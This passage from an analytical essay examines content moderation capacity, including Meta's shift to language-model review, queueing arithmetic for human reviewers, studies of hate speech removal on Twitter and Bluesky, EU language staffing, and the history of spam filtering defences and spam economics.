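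Human reviewers aren't fully independent either, because they follow the same guidelines and can misread an unclear rule in the same way. Shared errors are also easier to find and fix than individual ones. If ten reviewers each misunderstand something different, each has to be corrected separately. But if a model misclassifies a joke 10,000 times, the complaints will probably reveal a pattern, and one edit to the prompt may correct it.

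However, a single fault in an automated system can do much more damage before somebody notices than one confused reviewer could. Meta reports that a bug more than doubled its number of false positives on Facebook and Instagram during a very brief period in late 2025.

### Rules that fit the machine

Neumann and colleagues argue that this kind of moderation, which they call policy-as-prompt, looks more controllable than it is because prompts are easy to edit. A prompt influences a model's answers but doesn't guarantee them. The model's developer may also have written instructions that take priority over the platform's rules. For example, a forum for survivors of abuse might allow frank descriptions of violence, while the developer's instructions steer the model away from them. The forum's moderators would see their own rule in the prompt and might not know why the model repeatedly failed to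 apply it.

The paper's other concern is how communities govern themselves. Volunteer moderators work out what their rules mean, and when to change them, by discussing difficult posts. If a model makes the decisions, the volunteers lose practice and knowledge of their own community. They may reword their rules to suit the model, or hide the prompt to stop people using it to evade the rules, which would leave members subject to instructions they can't read. The paper concludes that language models should only assist or supplement human decisions, partly because a model can't take responsibility for removing a post.

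The concern about lost discussion seems right for a subreddit, where the people who apply the rules also write them, but it applies less to a company like Meta. Chakrabarti and colleagues explain that large platforms mostly don't let frontline reviewers use their own discretion, and give them black-and-white rules so that thousands of people will make the same decisions. Replacing a reviewer who has to follow such rules removes much less deliberation than replacing a volunteer who helped write a subreddit's rules.

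The company that runs moderation software can answer for its decisions and give users a person to appeal to, so a person doesn't need to confirm each one. If confirmation were required because software can't take responsibility, a person would also have to approve every hash match against known child abuse imagery, which few people would want. Someone would again have to read every generated post.

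### Meta gives half of its human review to language models

Meta uses language models for much more than assisting reviewers. The public radio station WYSU (2025) reported that in May 2025 Meta said the models were beginning to outperform people in select policy areas. Meta was also using them to take posts out of the review queue when it was highly confident that the posts broke no rules. This was a cautious place to start, because a mistake leaves a violating post up rather than removing a legitimate one. In December, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) described a test in which the models beat both its existing automation and its human review at detecting celebrity impersonation.

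In March 2026, Meta published more early results and its plan to give AI systems more of the enforcement work. One system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Another found twice as much violating sexual solicitation as reviewers did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta also plans to rely less on outside firms. These have included Accenture, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

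By June, language models had taken over about half of all human review requests at Meta, and the company planned to raise their share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. These figures come from the *Financial Times*, by way of The Decoder and Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). The newspaper also reported that the change should save billions of dollars a year. Meta disputes that cost is the reason and points to quality, saying that the models on average make 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing its rules and find 10% more actual violations.

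Whether the models wrongly remove fewer posts than human reviewers depends on what Meta counts as a mistake. Suppose a queue contains 10,000 violating posts, and the reviewers remove 8,000 of them along with 1,000 legitimate posts. The models remove 8,800 of the violating posts and make 13% fewer mistakes. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, the models make 870. If it also includes missed violations, the reviewers make 3,000 mistakes and the models make 2,610. The models miss 1,200 violating posts, so their other 1,410 mistakes must be wrongful removals.

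| | Human reviewers | Models, if mistakes are wrongful removals only | Models, if mistakes include misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating posts removed | 8,000 | 8,800 | 8,800 |
| Violating posts missed | 2,000 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Legitimate posts removed | 1,000 | 870 | 1,410 |
| Precision | 89% | 91% | 86% |

In the last column, Meta's claim is true and legitimate users are 41% worse off. Meta's wording fits the middle column better because it refers to mistakes made when enforcing against content, but the claim alone doesn't rule out the last column.

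The average can also hide large differences. Suppose people err equally often in every language. If the models made 20% fewer mistakes than people in the languages that account for nine tenths of decisions, and 50% more in the rest, they would still make 13% fewer overall. The improvement of over 60% for sexual solicitation suggests that gains also vary by rule. That figure comes from a separate test, but if it is anywhere near typical for that rule, the gains for some other rules must be well below 13%.

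Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) explains that the company compares its models' decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and deploys a model only when it consistently beats current methods. This is a sensible way to test whether a model applies the rules as Meta's experts do, but a poor way to find errors that the experts share. According to Heise, the models learned partly from earlier decisions by human reviewers, including decisions on appeals. If reviewers have long misread a particular dialect, the same misreading could be in both the training data and the expert decisions used to test the model, and the model would be marked correct for repeating it.

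A lower error rate doesn't guarantee fewer errors, because a model can review far more posts than the people it replaces. If it made 13% fewer mistakes per decision but twice as many decisions, total mistakes would rise by 74%. The platform might accept this because it would also catch more abuse, but more legitimate users would lose posts.

Some Meta staff doubt that the change is going well. One insider told the *Financial Times* that the models still removed or hid harmless posts, and that there was too little oversight for such a rapid rollout. Staff also complained that Meta lacked adequate measures of the models' performance, which Meta denies. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises a similar account that employees gave the *Guardian* in November. The employees said the systems handled nuance badly, especially outside English, and often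 wrongly removed posts. Some of the teams dealing with the results had shrunk to two thirds or half of their former size, and others no longer existed.

Meta answered the *Guardian* with the same two figures, 13% and 10%, and attributed them to its latest tests. By June it had already told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. Different models make different mistakes, so it would help to know which one produced these figures.

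The employees' accounts can't establish an error rate, because the employees are anonymous, many of their colleagues have lost work to the new systems, and people who handle complaints mostly see decisions that went wrong. But their accounts and Meta's averages could both be accurate. The models could be better overall but worse in Amharic, and users whose posts the models wrongly remove could find it harder than before to reach anyone who can help.

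Meta's published statistics give little sign that quality has collapsed. Precision on Instagram rose from more than 87% in the third quarter of 2025 to around 92% by mid-2026, while on Facebook it stayed at about 90%. These figures cover most of Meta's enforcement, including older classifiers, so they don't isolate the language models' contribution. Meta credits the models with reducing adult nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% of views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026.

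Part of that apparent fall could come from a change in how Meta measures prevalence. In March, the company said that it had also begun using AI to help with this measurement, and that its next reports would reflect the change. If the models that measure prevalence miss the same posts as the models that enforce the rules, those posts will stay on Facebook and be left out of the statistics. Having reviewers check a random sample of posts without seeing the models' answers would reveal the problem, provided Meta keeps enough reviewers who can read the languages involved.

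## How much human review can absorb

The number of reviewers a platform needs depends on how many items its software and users send for review. A simple queue model shows what happens as more items arrive, and why a platform may not notice a problem until it has fallen behind.

### A queue that stops emptying

Suppose a platform has 1,000 reviewers who each decide 360 items a day. Its review capacity is

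reviewers × items per reviewer per day = 1,000 × 360 = 360,000 items a day.

If classifiers and user reports flag 300,000 items a day, the team can review them all with time to spare. If generated posts raise the number to 450,000, the team falls 90,000 items further behind every day. After four days the backlog reaches 360,000 items, a full day's work for the whole team. After four weeks it is 2.52 million items, or a week's work.

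The platform can now hire 250 more people, flag fewer items, or let software decide more of them. Hiring is slow, partly because new reviewers need training, which at Meta takes several weeks for people who handle allegedly illegal content. The 250 hires would only stop the backlog from growing, and clearing the 2.52 million items already in it would take another 100 people 70 days. Flagging fewer items costs nothing, but those no longer flagged stay up without review, including the ones that violate the rules. Letting software decide removes the wait, but the platform has to accept the software's mistakes.

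The platform could also ask its reviewers to work faster. A reviewer who handles 360 items in an eight-hour day has 80 seconds for each. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that platform moderators handle 600 to 800 items a day, which leaves 36 to 48 seconds each. That is enough time to recognize an obvious scam, but not to work out whether two people who insult each other are old friends.

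### Why a large team gives little warning

Reviewers can have a backlog even when they have enough capacity on average, because items arrive in clumps. This causes little delay for large teams. If the 1,000 reviewers work in three shifts, about 333 are on duty at any moment, and one of them finishes an item roughly every quarter of a second, so an item that arrives when everyone is busy doesn't wait long.

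If items arrive at random and decision times vary, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 20 seconds when this team runs at 99% of capacity. For a lone reviewer at 99% of capacity, the average wait would be more than two hours.

But if arrivals rise to 101% of capacity, the large team falls behind by 3,600 items a day, and after a month a new item waits about seven hours. Because waiting times stay in seconds until arrivals exceed capacity and then grow to hours, the share of capacity in use gives managers a much better warning.

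Real arrivals are also less random than the formula assumes, since a news event or an organised campaign can send many items at once. If the flood of 450,000 items a day lasts only three days before arrivals return to 300,000, the team builds up a backlog of 270,000 items, then clears it in four and a half days. If the platform had earlier cut its staff so that they could decide only 310,000 items a day, users would notice no difference in an ordinary week, but the same flood would leave a backlog that took six weeks to clear.

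### When the reviewers went home

In March 2020 the pandemic forced platforms to send many reviewers home. Because review capacity fell suddenly for a reason unrelated to moderation, this period is the closest thing to a natural experiment on what reviewers contribute.

YouTube let its software remove more videos without waiting for a person. The company's transparency reports give these approximate figures:

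| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals appealed | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated after appeal | 41,000 | 160,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 49% |

Uploaders appealed just under 3% of removals in both quarters, but the share of appeals that succeeded doubled, and YouTube reinstated almost four times as many videos. The most likely explanation is that wrongful removals rose faster than total removals. YouTube had expected this, and said it had chosen to remove some legitimate videos rather than leave up more harmful ones.

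The comparison is imperfect because the first quarter includes the last two weeks of March, when the change had already begun, and because lockdowns presumably changed what people uploaded. The figures also reflect the drawbacks of a deliberately cautious setting on 2020 software, so they are weak evidence of how well current systems would do without reviewers.

In the same months, Facebook took action on fewer posts about suicide and self-injury, and said this was because it had fewer reviewers. Its shortage left up posts that reviewers would normally have removed, whereas YouTube's led to the removal of legitimate videos.

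Two weeks into the change, York and McSherry (2020) argued that automated moderation must be temporary, transparent and easily appealable, but platforms did not keep it temporary.

### Following half a million tweets

Removals and appeals can't show how much abuse a platform never reached. To measure that, researchers have to sample from all posts, flagged or not, and check later which are still up. Tonneau and colleagues did this for Twitter, now X, and their study is probably the best independent evidence on the limits of review.

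Researchers collected all 375 million public tweets from one 24-hour period in September 2022, about ten minutes after each was posted. They drew a sample of 540,000 of these in eight languages, with extra samples from four mainly English-speaking countries. Three native speakers read each sampled tweet and applied Twitter's rule, which banned attacks on people for characteristics such as race, religion or gender. General insults and swearing were offensive but allowed.

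On average across the languages studied, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, or roughly 225,000 a day in total. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Twitter removed less than the remaining 20%, because some of those tweets were deleted by the people who posted them. Only 8.6% had disappeared because Twitter suspended the account.

Hateful tweets disappeared about 2.6 percentage points more often than other tweets, a difference that could be due to chance. Being a scam raised a tweet's chance of removal by 29 points, and adult content raised it by 17. Tweets that called for violence were no more likely to disappear than other hateful tweets, and hateful tweets with more likes and replies were, if anything, less likely to disappear. Twitter's reviewers do not seem to have prioritized the worst or most widely seen hate speech.

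Elon Musk bought Twitter about a month after these tweets appeared and then cut the moderation staff, so the low removal rate could partly reflect the new management. The researchers think this matters little, because most removals happen within weeks and the old team was still in place for the first month.

### Bad at judging, good at sorting

Tonneau and colleagues tested several classifiers in each language, and none was accurate enough to remove the hateful tweets on its own. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall. A strict threshold missed most of the hate, and a loose one flagged mostly tweets that weren't hateful. Many of the false positives were the familiar ones, permitted insults and quotations.

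GPT-5.1, a large language model, found most of the hateful tweets but also flagged many others. It had only a short definition of hate speech and the text of a single tweet, and newer models have since overtaken it. A current LLM moderator with a full policy and the surrounding conversation might do better. Any improvement has a limit, though, because the human annotators agreed only moderately on which tweets were hateful, offensive or neutral.

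The same classifiers were much more useful for triage, or ranking the review queue. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. At the average rate of 0.29%, a million tweets contain 2,900 hateful ones, and the 32,000 tweets with the highest scores include about 1,450 of them. Removing all 32,000 automatically would delete 21 other tweets for every hateful one. But a reviewer who reads them finds a hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in every 345 in a random sample, so reviewers find about 16 times as many per hour.

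### The price of reading the top of the list

Tonneau and colleagues then simulated a review team that works this way. The software multiplies each tweet's hatefulness score by the logarithm of one plus its early engagement, meaning the likes, replies and shares it received in its first ten minutes. Reviewers start at the top of the list and read as far down as they can. The number of tweets they can decide in a day is

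moderators × tweets per hour × hours per day ÷ readers per tweet.

The simulation assumes that each moderator reads 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day, and that three moderators read each tweet independently. Each added moderator therefore allows decisions on about 267 more tweets a day. The simulation uses the staffing numbers X reported in 2023 and assumes that 31% of moderators' work concerned hate speech.

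With that staff, review would have prevented only 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over the six languages for which X gave numbers. It worked reasonably well in English, French and German but gave almost no protection in Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. The staffing figures show why. X had 81 German-speaking moderators, according to DutchNews' *X has just one person proficient in Dutch on moderation team* (2023), and 20 who worked mainly in Spanish, according to the Daily Dot. Yet people posted almost ten times as many tweets in Spanish as in German. On the simulation's assumptions, X could check about 6,700 German tweets a day for hate speech, but only about 1,650 Spanish ones.

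Researchers estimated that preventing 80% of engagement with hateful English tweets would have cost Twitter $66 million a year, or about 1.3% of its 2021 revenue. Covering all eight languages in the study would have cost 7.9% of revenue. If one person read each tweet instead of three, the cost for English would fall to 0.4%. The researchers compare these costs with the UK Online Safety Act's maximum fine of 10% of global turnover and conclude that the obstacle is how platforms allocate resources, not what the technology can do.

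That seems right for English, but it is much less certain for all eight languages together, because the cost comes close to the maximum fine and software ranks hate speech poorly in some languages, including Turkish and Arabic. The costs also cover only wages, not managers, training or offices. The maximum fine shows what a regulator could threaten, rather than what a company can comfortably pay.

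Preventing engagement with hateful tweets is cheaper than finding every one, because most have hardly any audience. Two thirds received no engagement in their first ten minutes, and the 11% with the most engagement received 80% of the total. Showing reviewers 80% of hateful English tweets, regardless of popularity, would have cost 8.2% of revenue.

Some of the simulation's assumptions favor the platform. It assumes that reviewers never misjudge a hateful tweet and that they act before it spreads further. It also measures success by engagement in the first ten minutes, the same engagement it uses to rank the tweets. In practice, that engagement would already have happened by the time a reviewer read the tweet. The estimate therefore holds only if tweets that do well early also attract most of the later engagement, which is plausible but untested here.

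The data also cover only the text of tweets, not images or video, and come from a single day before ChatGPT existed. The staffing numbers date from after Musk's cuts, so Twitter probably had more moderators that day than those numbers show.

### Ten times as many posts

The effect of a tenfold rise in volume on these results depends on which posts multiply. Starting from the million tweets in the triage example, the table shows how many a team would have to read to find half of the hateful ones if new posts get the same spread of scores as old posts of their kind.

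| | Before | Everything × 10 | Only hateful posts × 10 | Only other posts × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 2,900 | 29,000 | 29,000 | 2,900 |
| Other posts | 997,100 | 9,971,000 | 997,100 | 9,971,000 |
| Posts to read | 32,000 | 320,000 | about 45,000 | about 307,000 |
| Hateful posts found | 1,450 | 14,500 | 14,500 | 1,450 |
| Hateful posts missed | 1,450 | 14,500 | 14,500 | 1,450 |

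If the number of posts grows tenfold, so does the cost of reviewing them. Protecting English-speaking users as well as before would then cost about 13% of revenue, which is more than the maximum British fine, and generated posts are unlikely to bring in ten times the advertising. Using one reviewer per tweet instead of three would lower the cost to about 4% of revenue, which the platform might still be able to afford.

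If only hateful posts multiply, reviewers need to read just 41% more posts to find the same share of them, because the top of the list holds far more hate and about as much of everything else. But users are still worse off, because the number of missed hateful posts rises from 1,450 to 14,500. To get back to 1,450, the team would have to find 95% of the hateful posts, which means reading much further down the list, where they are scarce.

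In the last column, ten times as many harmless posts would require nearly ten times as much reading, even though the amount of hate speech stays the same. This assumes that the new posts resemble hate speech as often as ordinary tweets do. Bland advertising copy would mostly score too low to reach reviewers, but a flood of crude political insults would overwhelm them.

The table leaves out engagement, which could help the platform a great deal. In the simulation, a tweet with no early engagement gets a ranking score of zero, because the logarithm of one is zero. A million generated posts that nobody likes or answers would therefore sit at the bottom of the list and take up no review time. But as with music streaming, a person who can generate the posts can often fake the audience too. Bots that like each other's posts would push them up the list and could keep reviewers busy with offensive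 but permitted material while real abuse waits.

### Who reads Latvian

A platform can't move its reviewers freely between queues, because a reviewer who speaks only German can't judge an insult in Polish. The DSA requires the largest platforms to report how many moderators they have for each official EU language. The table shows Meta's (2025) figures for Facebook and Instagram in the first half of 2025, alongside Facebook's monthly users in the countries where each language is mainly spoken.

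| Language | Reviewers | Facebook users | Users per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| German (Germany and Austria) | 635 | 37.1 million | 58,000 |
| Italian | 343 | 36.5 million | 106,000 |
| Romanian | 84 | 12.6 million | 150,000 |
| Polish | 135 | 24.5 million | 181,000 |
| Lithuanian | 11 | 2.2 million | 200,000 |
| Latvian | 3 | 1.1 million | 367,000 |

Meta had one reviewer for Maltese and none for Irish. It also had about 4,600 reviewers worldwide for material such as nudity, which people can usually review without knowing a particular language.

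Small languages are harder to moderate than their ratios of users to reviewers suggest. If the three Latvian reviewers cover the day in shifts, only one is on duty at a time, like the lone reviewer whose queue exceeded two hours at 99% of capacity. When one is ill, the team loses a third of its capacity. A small team therefore needs proportionally more spare capacity than a large one to give users the same service.

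Other platforms differ widely in how they allocate moderators across languages. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compared moderator numbers from 2023 and 2024 with estimates of how much people post in each language. On X, Italian and Bulgarian had similar numbers of moderators, although Italian had 78 times as many posts. About 16 million X users in the EU lived in countries where the platform had no moderators for the national language. YouTube did better, with more moderators relative to volume for most EU languages than for English.

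The number of EU moderators has fallen at both TikTok and Meta. TikTok had 6,354 in the first half of 2024, including six for Estonian and none for Maltese or Irish, according to Euronews (2024). By the first half of 2026 it had 3,738, according to Social Media Today. That was 41% fewer than two years earlier, but 64 more than in the previous half-year. In the same period, software made 94.1% of TikTok's removals without human review. Drecksler (2026) reports that Meta's EU moderation staff fell from about 7,700 in March to about 5,900, in line with the company's plan to shift the work to AI systems.

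These cuts don't prove that either company has fallen behind, because a smaller team may keep up if software settles more cases before they reach the queue. Headcounts alone can't settle the question. An outsider would also need to know how many items arrive for review in each language and how many a reviewer can decide. The headcounts are also hard to interpret. Trujillo and colleagues note that platforms may count a moderator once for every language they speak, and that X reported slightly more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total. YouTube listed 6,024 moderators with no particular language and didn't explain what they do.

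### Seconds for nudity, days for threats

Bluesky, a social network similar to X, publishes a record of its moderation labels, so outsiders can measure how long labelling takes. A label can hide a post or put a warning in front of it. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) analysed labels on 10.6 million posts from 2025 in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* and found that labelling happened at two very different speeds.

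| Label | Posts labelled | Median delay after posting |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual imagery without nudity | 2.2 million | 6 seconds |
| Graphic media | 94,000 | 5 seconds |
| Rude | 220,000 | 8.4 days |
| Threat | 12,000 | 10.8 days |
| Intolerant | 38,000 | 13.0 days |

Bluesky's own transparency report confirms that software applies nearly all the fast labels and people apply the slow ones. The delay starts when a post goes up, so it includes any time before somebody reported the post, and the review queue may account for only part of it. The cause of the delay matters little to someone who receives a threat. By the eleventh day, most people who were going to see the post have probably seen it.

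The three slow labels add up to about 740 posts a day, which three of the reviewers from the worked example could decide. Bluesky's moderators presumably spend most of their time on reports that don't lead to a label, so the number of violations a team acts on is a poor measure of its workload.

The researchers also read 1,000 random posts and judged 27 of them harmful under Bluesky's policies. Bluesky had labelled six of these, a recall of 22%, though with so few harmful posts the true recall could plausibly be between about 11% and 41%. Software had caught six of the ten posts in the categories it handles, but Bluesky had labelled none of the 17 in the categories that depend on people.

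Human reviewers could have checked some of the images the software missed. Singh and colleagues searched for unlabelled images that closely resembled labelled ones and found 36 harmful images that Bluesky's system had overlooked. The classifier had given 22 of them a relevant score below the threshold for a label. The system ignores such scores, at least in the version of its code that Bluesky made public in 2024. A triage queue would send those images to moderators, along with many harmless ones with similar scores, and the moderators already take more than a week to label a threat.

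## Spam filtering as a long-run test of automated defence

Long before generative AI, email providers were receiving more unwanted messages than they could have hired people to review. According to industry estimates used in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (Laurie and Clayton, 2004), people sent about 72 billion emails a day in mid-2004, roughly 65% of them spam. That came to about 80 spam messages and 45 wanted ones per user per day. A reviewer who decides 700 items a day could have covered fewer than six users, and most people wouldn't want a stranger reading their mail.

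Email remained usable because providers added one automated defence after another. Each one stopped some spam and pushed spammers to adopt a new method, which the next defence had to deal with.

### From forbidden words to word counts

Early filters relied on hand-written rules, such as one that rejects any message containing "Viagra". These rules were easy to write, but spammers soon evaded them with simple misspellings such as "V1agra" and "un$ubscribe", as MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003) describes. A keyword rule also ignores the rest of the message, so it would block a pharmacist's order along with the spam.

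In 2002 the programmer Paul Graham's *A Plan for Spam* popularised a different approach, in which software works out which words matter. The user supplies a few thousand spam messages and a few thousand wanted ones, and the software counts how often each word appears in each group. When a new message arrives, the software combines the evidence from its words using Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability.

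Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the odds that a new message is spam start at 1 to 1. The message contains a word that is 50 times commoner in spam than in wanted mail. The odds rise to 50 to 1, which is a probability of 50 ÷ 51, or 98%. If the message contains a second such word, and the filter treats the two as independent, the odds rise to 2,500 to 1, or 99.96%. In general,

odds of spam = starting odds × ratio for first word × ratio for second word × …

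where each ratio is the word's frequency in spam divided by its frequency in wanted mail. Words that are commoner in wanted mail have ratios below one. If a colleague's surname is 50 times commoner in wanted mail, it cancels out one of the spam words. Misspellings stop helping the spammer once the filter has seen a few of them, because hardly any wanted mail contains "V1agra", and its ratio is therefore even higher than that of the correct spelling.

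The independence assumption is false. A commenter on Slashdot (2003) quotes an example from Graham, in which "sex" alone gives a 97% chance of spam, "sexy" alone gives 99%, and the two together give 99.97%. But a message that contains one of these words is much more likely than average to contain the other. If the two words always appeared together, the second would add no information. The pair would then justify only 98%, and the filter would have overstated the odds of spam fiftyfold.

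The filter works anyway because it only has to put each message in the right folder. If it treats everything above 90% as spam, then 98% and 99.96% lead to the same decision. Related words exaggerate the evidence in wanted mail too, since a message about a work project often contains several project words, so most messages land far from the threshold on the correct side. Most mistakes come from messages with mixed evidence, where the filter counts a cluster of related words several times. Because of this overcounting, a score of 99.96% does not reliably mean that only one such message in 2,500 is legitimate.

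Bayesian spam filters existed before 2002. Graham reports in *Better Bayesian Filtering* that two research groups presented them at the same conference in 1998. The better of the two filters caught 92% of spam and wrongly flagged 1.16% of wanted mail. For the average user of 2004, that would leave about six spam messages a day in the inbox and hide a wanted message every other day. Graham's own filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000, or about two every five days for the same user, and flagged no wanted mail. But he tested it on his own mail, and finding no false positives in one person's mail doesn't mean the true rate is zero.

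Training on one person's mail also helps explain why the method works so well. The Slashdot commenter points out that a gynaecologist's filter probably wouldn't treat "sex" as a sign of spam, because the word would be common in the doctor's ordinary mail. An accountant's filter can treat the word differently, and nobody has to write a policy on when it is acceptable.

### Judging the sender instead of the message

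Word filters can check a message only after the mail server has received it. Blocklists record the internet addresses of machines that have recently sent spam, so a server can refuse their connections before accepting any text. Many blocklist operators find these machines with spam traps, which are email addresses that no real person uses, so any mail sent to them is almost certainly unsolicited.

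Spammers responded by sending mail from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers under one operator's control. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) secretly joined a large botnet called Storm and checked its machines against a widely used blocklist. Of 40,864 machines that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on the list at some point. Most of those were on it before the researchers saw them receive any orders to send spam, and the rest typically appeared on it within an hour and a half.

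That is fast, but blocking by address also affects legitimate users, because a whole office or university department may share one internet address. The busiest address in the Storm data belonged to an academic network and had 19 infected machines behind it, so a server that blocked it would also have blocked any healthy machines there. The list was also erratic. A typical infected machine went on and off it five times, mostly because of mass delistings that looked like maintenance faults.

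Internet addresses are a crude way to identify a sender, and the name in the "From" line used to be worse, because the basic email protocol lets anyone write any address there. Three later standards make that line more trustworthy:

- SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets the owner of a domain, such as a bank's web address, publish a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a cryptographic signature, which the receiving server checks against a key that the domain publishes.
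- DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) checks that the domain that passed one of those tests matches the one the reader sees. It also lets the domain's owner ask receivers to quarantine or reject mail that fails.

Authentication gives each domain an identity that is hard to forge, so a provider can keep a record of how that domain behaves. Providers trust a domain with ten years of wanted mail more than one registered yesterday. Authentication doesn't establish that a message is wanted, because a spammer can register a new domain and authenticate its mail. The standards also cause false positives. A forwarded message can fail SPF because it arrives from a server that isn't on the domain's list, and a mailing list that adds a footer can invalidate the DKIM signature.

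For years, many legitimate senders didn't authenticate their mail, so providers couldn't reject all mail that lacked authentication. In February 2024 Google began requiring it from anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. These senders must also offer one-click unsubscribing and keep the share of messages that recipients report as spam below 0.3%. Google later said that Gmail users had received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a fall of 65%. Some of that fall must have come from legitimate senders fixing their settings, so it doesn't measure how much spam stopped.

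The rule puts most of the work on organisations that send email in bulk, which only have to do it once. Someone who writes twenty emails a day doesn't have to do anything.

### Twenty-eight sales from 350 million messages

Spam continued through all of this because it made money. To find out how much, Kanich and colleagues used their position inside Storm to change the links in some of the spam it was already sending. The new links led to researcher-controlled copies of the spammers' websites. The copied pharmacy took no payments or personal details, so the researchers counted a "sale" when a visitor reached the purchase page.

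Over 26 days, the Storm botnet tried to send nearly 350 million pharmacy advertisements with altered links, and 28 of them led to a sale, or one per 12.4 million messages. The sales would have brought in $2,731.88, an average of just under $100 each. The researchers estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of Storm's activity, which would put revenue from the whole pharmacy campaign at around $7,000 a day. They stress that this is one campaign by one botnet, and 28 sales is a small number to extrapolate from.

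Hardly any of the messages reached a person. The researchers also had Storm send spam to test accounts. About one pharmacy message in 15,000 reached a Gmail inbox, one in 58,000 reached a Yahoo inbox, and none reached a Hotmail inbox. A commercial filter at the researchers' university let through one in 760.

These numbers fit the break-even formula for generated abuse, which compares the cost of an item with what it earns. The campaign earned about $7.86 per million messages. Hiring someone to send them cost a bit under $80 per million at the time, about ten times the revenue. The researchers inferred that Storm's owners were probably advertising the pharmacy themselves, since nobody who paid the market price could have made a profit. Spam was therefore still profitable for a gang with its own botnet, but filters seem to have made it unprofitable for anyone who had to hire one.

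Filters can also increase the amount of spam. If a provider improves its filter from blocking 99% of spam to blocking 99.9%, a spammer has to send ten times as many messages to reach the same number of people. Kanich and colleagues list higher volume among spammers' responses to filtering, along with botnets and varied wording. The amount of spam arriving at a server is therefore a poor measure of whether the defence is failing.

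Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million in revenue worldwide. Other people therefore lost around $100 for each dollar of revenue. The true ratio is probably higher, because the estimate compares costs in America alone with worldwide revenue, which is larger than profit. The $20 billion is the cost with filters in place, and Rao and Reiley note that it would be much higher if companies hadn't invested in them.

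### Why postage paid in computing time failed

Even a tiny postage charge ought to put a spammer out of business if each message earns less than a thousandth of a cent. Collecting the money would require a billing system for the whole world's email, so in 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed requiring computing time instead. Before sending a message, the sender's computer has to solve a puzzle that takes a while to solve but almost no time to check. In one version, hashcash, the computer scrambles the recipient's address, the time and a number together, and keeps trying new numbers until the result begins with enough zeros. The delay wouldn't be noticeable to someone writing to a few friends, but a spammer writing to millions of people would need a great many computers.

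Laurie and Clayton worked out how hard the puzzle would have to be. They did this in two ways.

The first calculation assumes that spammers buy their own machines. A machine cost at most about $1 a day to run, including the purchase price, electricity and connection, and a spammer might want to earn another $1 a day from it. Spammers had once charged advertisers as much as 0.1 cents per message, and could perhaps do so again. At that price, a spammer must send 2,000 messages a day to earn $2. To keep each machine below that number and make spamming unprofitable, the puzzle has to take 43 seconds.

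Laurie and Clayton consider the second case, in which spammers steal their computing time, more realistic. With a million hijacked machines, spam would fall to 1% of the volume of legitimate mail only if each machine could send no more than 250 messages a day. To impose that limit, each message would have to require a puzzle that takes nearly six minutes to solve.

Excluding mailing lists, the average machine sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, well below either limit, though the heaviest senders could still exceed them. Laurie and Clayton examined a day of outgoing mail from about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider and counted those the puzzle would stop from sending their usual mail.

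| | If spammers buy machines | If spammers hijack a million machines |
|---|---|---|
| Messages allowed per machine per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Computing time per message | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Customers blocked, by daily use | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Customers blocked, by hourly use | 5% | 13% |

The first column of the daily row allows for ordinary people's computers being up to four times slower than a spammer's. The hourly row matters because many people switch on a computer, send a batch of mail and switch it off, whereas a hijacked machine can solve puzzles all night. Some of the blocked customers were probably running mailing lists, which the scheme might exempt, but Laurie and Clayton expected the scheme to block other businesses too.

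The scheme fails because it demands the same computation from every sender, and spammers use hijacked computers to do it. According to a commentary on CircleID, a site about internet infrastructure, Dwork herself agreed that hijacked machines had made the idea unusable. The same commentary describes a later proposal by Camp and Liu to combine puzzles with sender reputation. When a machine that has never sent mail starts sending it, the mail has a better than 95% chance of being spam, so it makes sense to demand more work from unknown machines than from established ones. This is much better targeted, but up to one newcomer in twenty is legitimate and has to do as much work as a spammer. Any platform that limits new accounts also burdens legitimate newcomers.

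### Three banks

A spammer can replace a blocked computer in minutes, so researchers looked for something that would take longer to replace. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion web links from spam over three months in 2010, traced the businesses behind them, and bought pills, fake watches and pirated software from the sites.

One example shows how many parts a spam sale needed. A botnet sent an advertisement for Viagra. The link used a domain from a Russian registrar, a name server in China and a web server in Brazil. The payment page was in Turkey and the merchant's bank was in Azerbaijan. Ten days later, the pills arrived from Chennai, India.

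Most of these parts were cheap and plentiful. A domain could cost less than a dollar, there were roughly 900 accredited registrars for common domains, and millions of hijacked computers could host a website. But only 13 banks had handled the 76 purchases for which the researchers got bank details. Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods, weighted by how much spam advertised each seller. Opening a new merchant account took days or weeks of checks. When the researchers kept buying for another four months, many sellers had changed banks, but most of those had moved to another bank already on the list. Only one new bank appeared, and three pharmacy sellers had switched to it.

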